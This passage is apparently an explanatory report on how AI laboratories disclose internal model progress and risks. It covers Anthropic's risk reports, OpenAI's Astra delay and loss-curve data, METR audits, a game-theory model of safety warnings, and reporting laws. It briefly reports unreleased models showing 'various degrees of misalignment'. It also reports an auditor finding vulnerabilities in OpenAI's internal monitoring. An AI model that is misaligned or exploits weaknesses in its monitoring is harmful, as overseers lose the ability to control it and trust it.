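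Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they couldn't test Model 2. Once they knew it existed, they speculated about why the company hadn't released it. Mowshowitz suggested that it might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory models. That is probably right, given its modest lead on the general index, but a company with a more worrying reason could have given the same explanation.

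Mowshowitz had doubted that periodic risk reports would be worth much, but this report changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered new and sometimes alarming information. His approval was conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### The Astra delay and Anthropic's decision not to pause

That same August, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On August 18 it said it was also pausing some model work. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the company gave a reason at once, so people were able to argue about whether it was good enough.

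Helen Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought it was a sincere effort and that more researchers would have left without it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). By September 8, Astra was on sale with limits on its cybersecurity abilities.

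Days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Some observers found this suspicious because the company is known for caution. An AI analyst called ChrisGPT told Axios that if everyone else slowed down, Anthropic's refusal to pause "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first".

The decision not to pause in August was weak evidence of a secret lead, because in February Anthropic had already softened its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anyone who knew about this change should have expected no pause, whether or not Anthropic had made a hidden breakthrough. When a laboratory publishes its rules in advance, people have less reason to speculate about its later decisions.

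### OpenAI's record of its own progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a measure of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it.

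The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Before each token of a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text, so a lower figure is better, and a model with a log-perplexity of L typically gives the right token a probability of

e^−L.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Assuming the standard natural logarithms, those scores correspond to giving the right token a probability of 37 and 40 percent. A model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent.

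*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

Outsiders could repeat the fit but not the measurements behind it, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. They also couldn't rule out technical problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4 and might not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 90 tokens instead of 100, a score of 0.90 becomes 1.00 even though the model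 predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, which Mowshowitz thought unlikely but possible.

The data helped settle an old argument about whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining was still producing gains. But those who had suspected a plateau were partly right about the past. As Mowshowitz pointed out, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training.

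New speculation centered on why the curve had bent. Readers inclined to believe that AI was already improving itself could see the bend as confirmation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing well, but a curve of scores alone can't distinguish it from self-improvement. Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power and which new methods went into each model, which is the information OpenAI has most reason to protect.

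Two broad indexes of model capabilities do not show the same sudden break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On December 5, METR tentatively explained the difference by suggesting that some models benefit more than others from writing longer answers. Forecasters should therefore not read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold acceleration of AI in general.

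Disclosure can also lower expectations. A day before Pachocki's post, Naam (2026) used other internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts overstate the pace of AI progress. These forecasts predict the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Naam calculated that one popular method of projecting this length from test scores gave a figure 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in real work, and 41 times what Google's managed.

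On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer reacted to OpenAI's post by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) described as "responding in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. One exchange between two companies that both say they want to pace AI development is weak evidence of a pattern, but it shows that a rival can respond to a disclosure with something other than a faster training run.

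The companies still disagree about what to do with the numbers. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that loss has drawbacks as a limit, and it doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52 percent as fast as frontier capability. If laboratories' private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

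### What people make of a redaction

Laboratories can let an outsider see more than they publish. METR examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

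METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, so readers knew roughly how much they were missing. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment moved many people toward expecting powerful AI sooner.

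People tried to infer what the assessment left out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed in one of its graphs that two of Anthropic's numbered internal models shared dates with public ones. dprkay took them to be versions of the same pretrained models, and assumed that "Model 4" was a Mythos model because of its timing and high score. When OpenAI released its loss data, Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic, but stressed that he had no private information.

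These guesses were narrower than the ones about Q*, since they concerned only which model a dot on a graph stood for. The people who posted them also labeled them as guesses. Partial disclosure seems to have improved the speculation more than it reduced it, though a handful of forum posts is too little evidence to establish that.

### Why an advanced laboratory may hide a danger

A laboratory that publishes a warning helps defenders but may also alert a competitor. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* models how this tradeoff affects what laboratories are willing to publish.

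Laboratory A has tested a model. Only A knows whether the tests proved that the model has a dangerous capability, whether A's research is advanced, and what a warning would cost to prepare. "Advanced" means that A has passed a technical milestone but its rival, laboratory B, can still catch up. If A has proof of danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't invent proof, and the warning doesn't directly reveal how advanced A is. Defenders act on the warning, while B decides whether to keep to its research plan or speed up (called "pursuit").

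In Ding's example, speeding up costs B 3 units, plus another 3 in risk if the danger is real. It is worth 10 if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. If B thinks after a warning that A is advanced with probability m, it expects to gain

10m − 6,

so it speeds up only if m is at least 60 percent.

Tests find proof of danger 20 percent of the time. Of the laboratories that find proof, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. Without news, B would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up. If every laboratory with proof published it, then after a warning m, the probability that the laboratory is advanced, would be 70 percent, and B would always speed up.

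But A can choose to stay silent. A warning brings it a return b, from the reduced risk of an accident and any outside reward, and costs it an amount k, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Pursuit costs A another 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. If B pursues after a share x of warnings, A publishes when

k ≤ b − 3x if it is advanced, and k ≤ b − x if it is not.

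The fear of pursuit therefore silences advanced laboratories more often, even when they have exactly the same proof of danger.

Suppose the return is 4. If B never pursued, a third of both kinds would warn, m would be 70 percent, and B would want to pursue after all. If B always pursued, only 8.3 percent of the advanced laboratories with proof would warn, compared with 25 percent of the others. Then m would fall to 44 percent, and pursuit would no longer pay. The two sides balance only when m is exactly 60 percent:

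0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6.

The solution is x = 0.606, so a warning triggers pursuit 60.6 percent of the time. Among laboratories with proof, 18.2 percent of the advanced ones and 28.3 percent of the others warn.

More generally, let q be the share of laboratories with proof that are advanced, u the probability at which B starts to pursue, and K_H and K_L the losses that pursuit causes advanced and other laboratories. A warning never causes pursuit if q is no more than u. If q is larger, the chance of pursuit is

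b / [K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)],

up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 4 divided by 6.6.

Ding assumes that a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and that pursuit raises it by 4. On average, a warning lowers the chance by about 0.58 points. Only 4.24 percent of all tests lead to a warning, so the overall risk of 3.6 percent falls by 0.024 points.

Paying laboratories to publish more can increase risk. If an outside reward raises the return from 4 to 7, B always pursues, and warnings increase the overall risk by 0.077 points. Risk in the example is lowest at a return of about 2.5. Up to a return of 6.6, a larger reward leads to more warnings and more pursuit, while the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60 percent. A regulator who saw only the published warnings would not notice that the race had sped up.

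In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if Lab A gets no outside reward for publishing them. Lab A would suffer in an accident too, so it would have no reason to publish a warning that made one more likely. This is less reassuring if the lab also benefits from the publicity, as it may before a share offering.

### Adding a confidential channel

A laboratory could also report the danger to defenders without its rival finding out. Ding assumes that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and so lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. Such a report brings the laboratory a return of 3.75 instead of 4.

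An advanced laboratory now gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, and it would lose 3 if B pursued it. If B pursued after more than one public warning in twelve, every advanced laboratory would choose the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that weren't worth chasing, and B would stop pursuing them. The chance of pursuit after a public warning therefore settles at 0.25 divided by 3, or 8.3 percent. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. More laboratories of both kinds report, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024.

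The same numbers also show what would happen if laboratories had to report every proof of danger. The last two rows of the table extend Ding's example in this way:

| Arrangement | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only, return of 4 | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary, public only, return of 7 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 8.3% | −0.159 |
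| Compulsory and public | 100% | +0.200 |
| Compulsory and confidential | – | −0.400 |

A compulsory public warning does harm here because laboratories can no longer hide their advances, so B always pursues. The compulsory confidential report works best, but its benefit would disappear if half of such reports leaked and each leak caused pursuit. A laboratory that has to report what it finds might also run fewer tests.

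All these figures are calculated from parameters that Ding chose to illustrate the model, not from measurements of AI laboratories. With a different q or u, a public warning might cause no pursuit at all. The model also leaves out test scores, which Anthropic published along with its Mythos warning and which show much more directly how far ahead a laboratory is.

### What laboratories have to report

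California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework that covers risks from using models internally, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They send their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith, so a false denial about such risk could be illegal.

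New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours.

The EU AI Act applies less directly to internal models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, a threshold of computing power, which may be before its release. Most other duties begin when the company puts the model on the EU market, and they may not apply to a model it uses only internally. Under the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks. They publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

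According to Altman's summary of the September 2026 White House accord, the companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| Rule | What it covers for internal models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California officials |
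| RAISE Act | Duties largely modeled on SB 53, from 2027 | New York officials |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice of very large models; risk reports mainly for released ones | The Commission; sometimes a public summary |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside audits, voluntary | Auditors, at least |
| Anthropic's own policy | Risk reports every three to six months, voluntary | The public, with redactions |

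Most of what laboratories must report about internal models goes to officials. This may help a government respond to a real danger, but it does little to stop rumors, because the people spreading them can't read the reports, and officials who know a rumor is false may not be free to say so.

### Choosing what to publish, and when

When a laboratory publishes on fixed dates, rivals learn nothing from the timing, whereas they can infer from an unscheduled warning that something has happened. But scheduled reports go out of date. Anthropic's August report described the company as of July 15. Its policy allows six months between reports and data up to 30 days old, so just before a new report appears, the public may be relying on information about seven months old.

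Anthropic also promises an extra report within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This makes silence more informative, as in the theory of unraveling. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that Anthropic has such a model, and expect it to disclose one on time in 80 percent of cases. If 30 days pass without a report, the chance falls to about 2 percent, or to about 5 percent if they expect disclosure in only half of cases. The deadline runs from the day Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so a slow internal debate can postpone it.

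Scores are usually safer to publish than methods. A competitor who learns that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen to 0.76 knows what is possible but not how to achieve it. Publishing scores can still spur rivals, since even a false rumor that someone had solved a problem was enough to make OpenAI try to solve it. Scores also leave people guessing about their causes, as gw's post shows. Publishing scores and keeping methods secret looks like the best compromise, provided that laboratories agree on common tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves may not be comparable, because their tokenizers and test texts can differ.

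Outside audits are worth their cost, judging by what they have found. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose small sample and coarse questions made it poor evidence about risk. Anthropic would probably not have included this criticism in its own report. According to METR, an auditor who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks with a colleague from another organization found several new vulnerabilities.

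Audits are slow, however, and a public rumor can spread and fade long before an auditor finishes. METR's reviews of the August report came out on October 20 and November 5, more than two months after the report. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

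### When disclosure makes a race worse

Opponents of disclosure are right that when two laboratories are almost level and a small lead is decisive, telling each how close the other is can make both cut corners. OpenAI's loss curve might have that effect even if every number is accurate. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic might too, if a competitor concludes from it that a small lead will soon become permanent, and a laboratory that reports such a speedup honestly could do as much damage as one that exaggerates it.

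Critics also point out that warnings require little of the companies that issue them. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasts the companies' papers on AI risk with their share offerings and product launches in the same weeks, and argues that the launches are their real commitments. This is a good reason to discount general calls for caution. It applies less to Model 2's scores or OpenAI's loss data, which are specific enough for an auditor to check and help competitors as well as the company's image.

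AI laboratories form beliefs about their rivals even when those rivals keep quiet, and some safety commitments depend on those beliefs. Anthropic has promised to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It can rarely get such evidence while its competitors keep their progress secret. A false rumor that one of them is close could leave Anthropic unsure of its lead, and the promise would then not apply.
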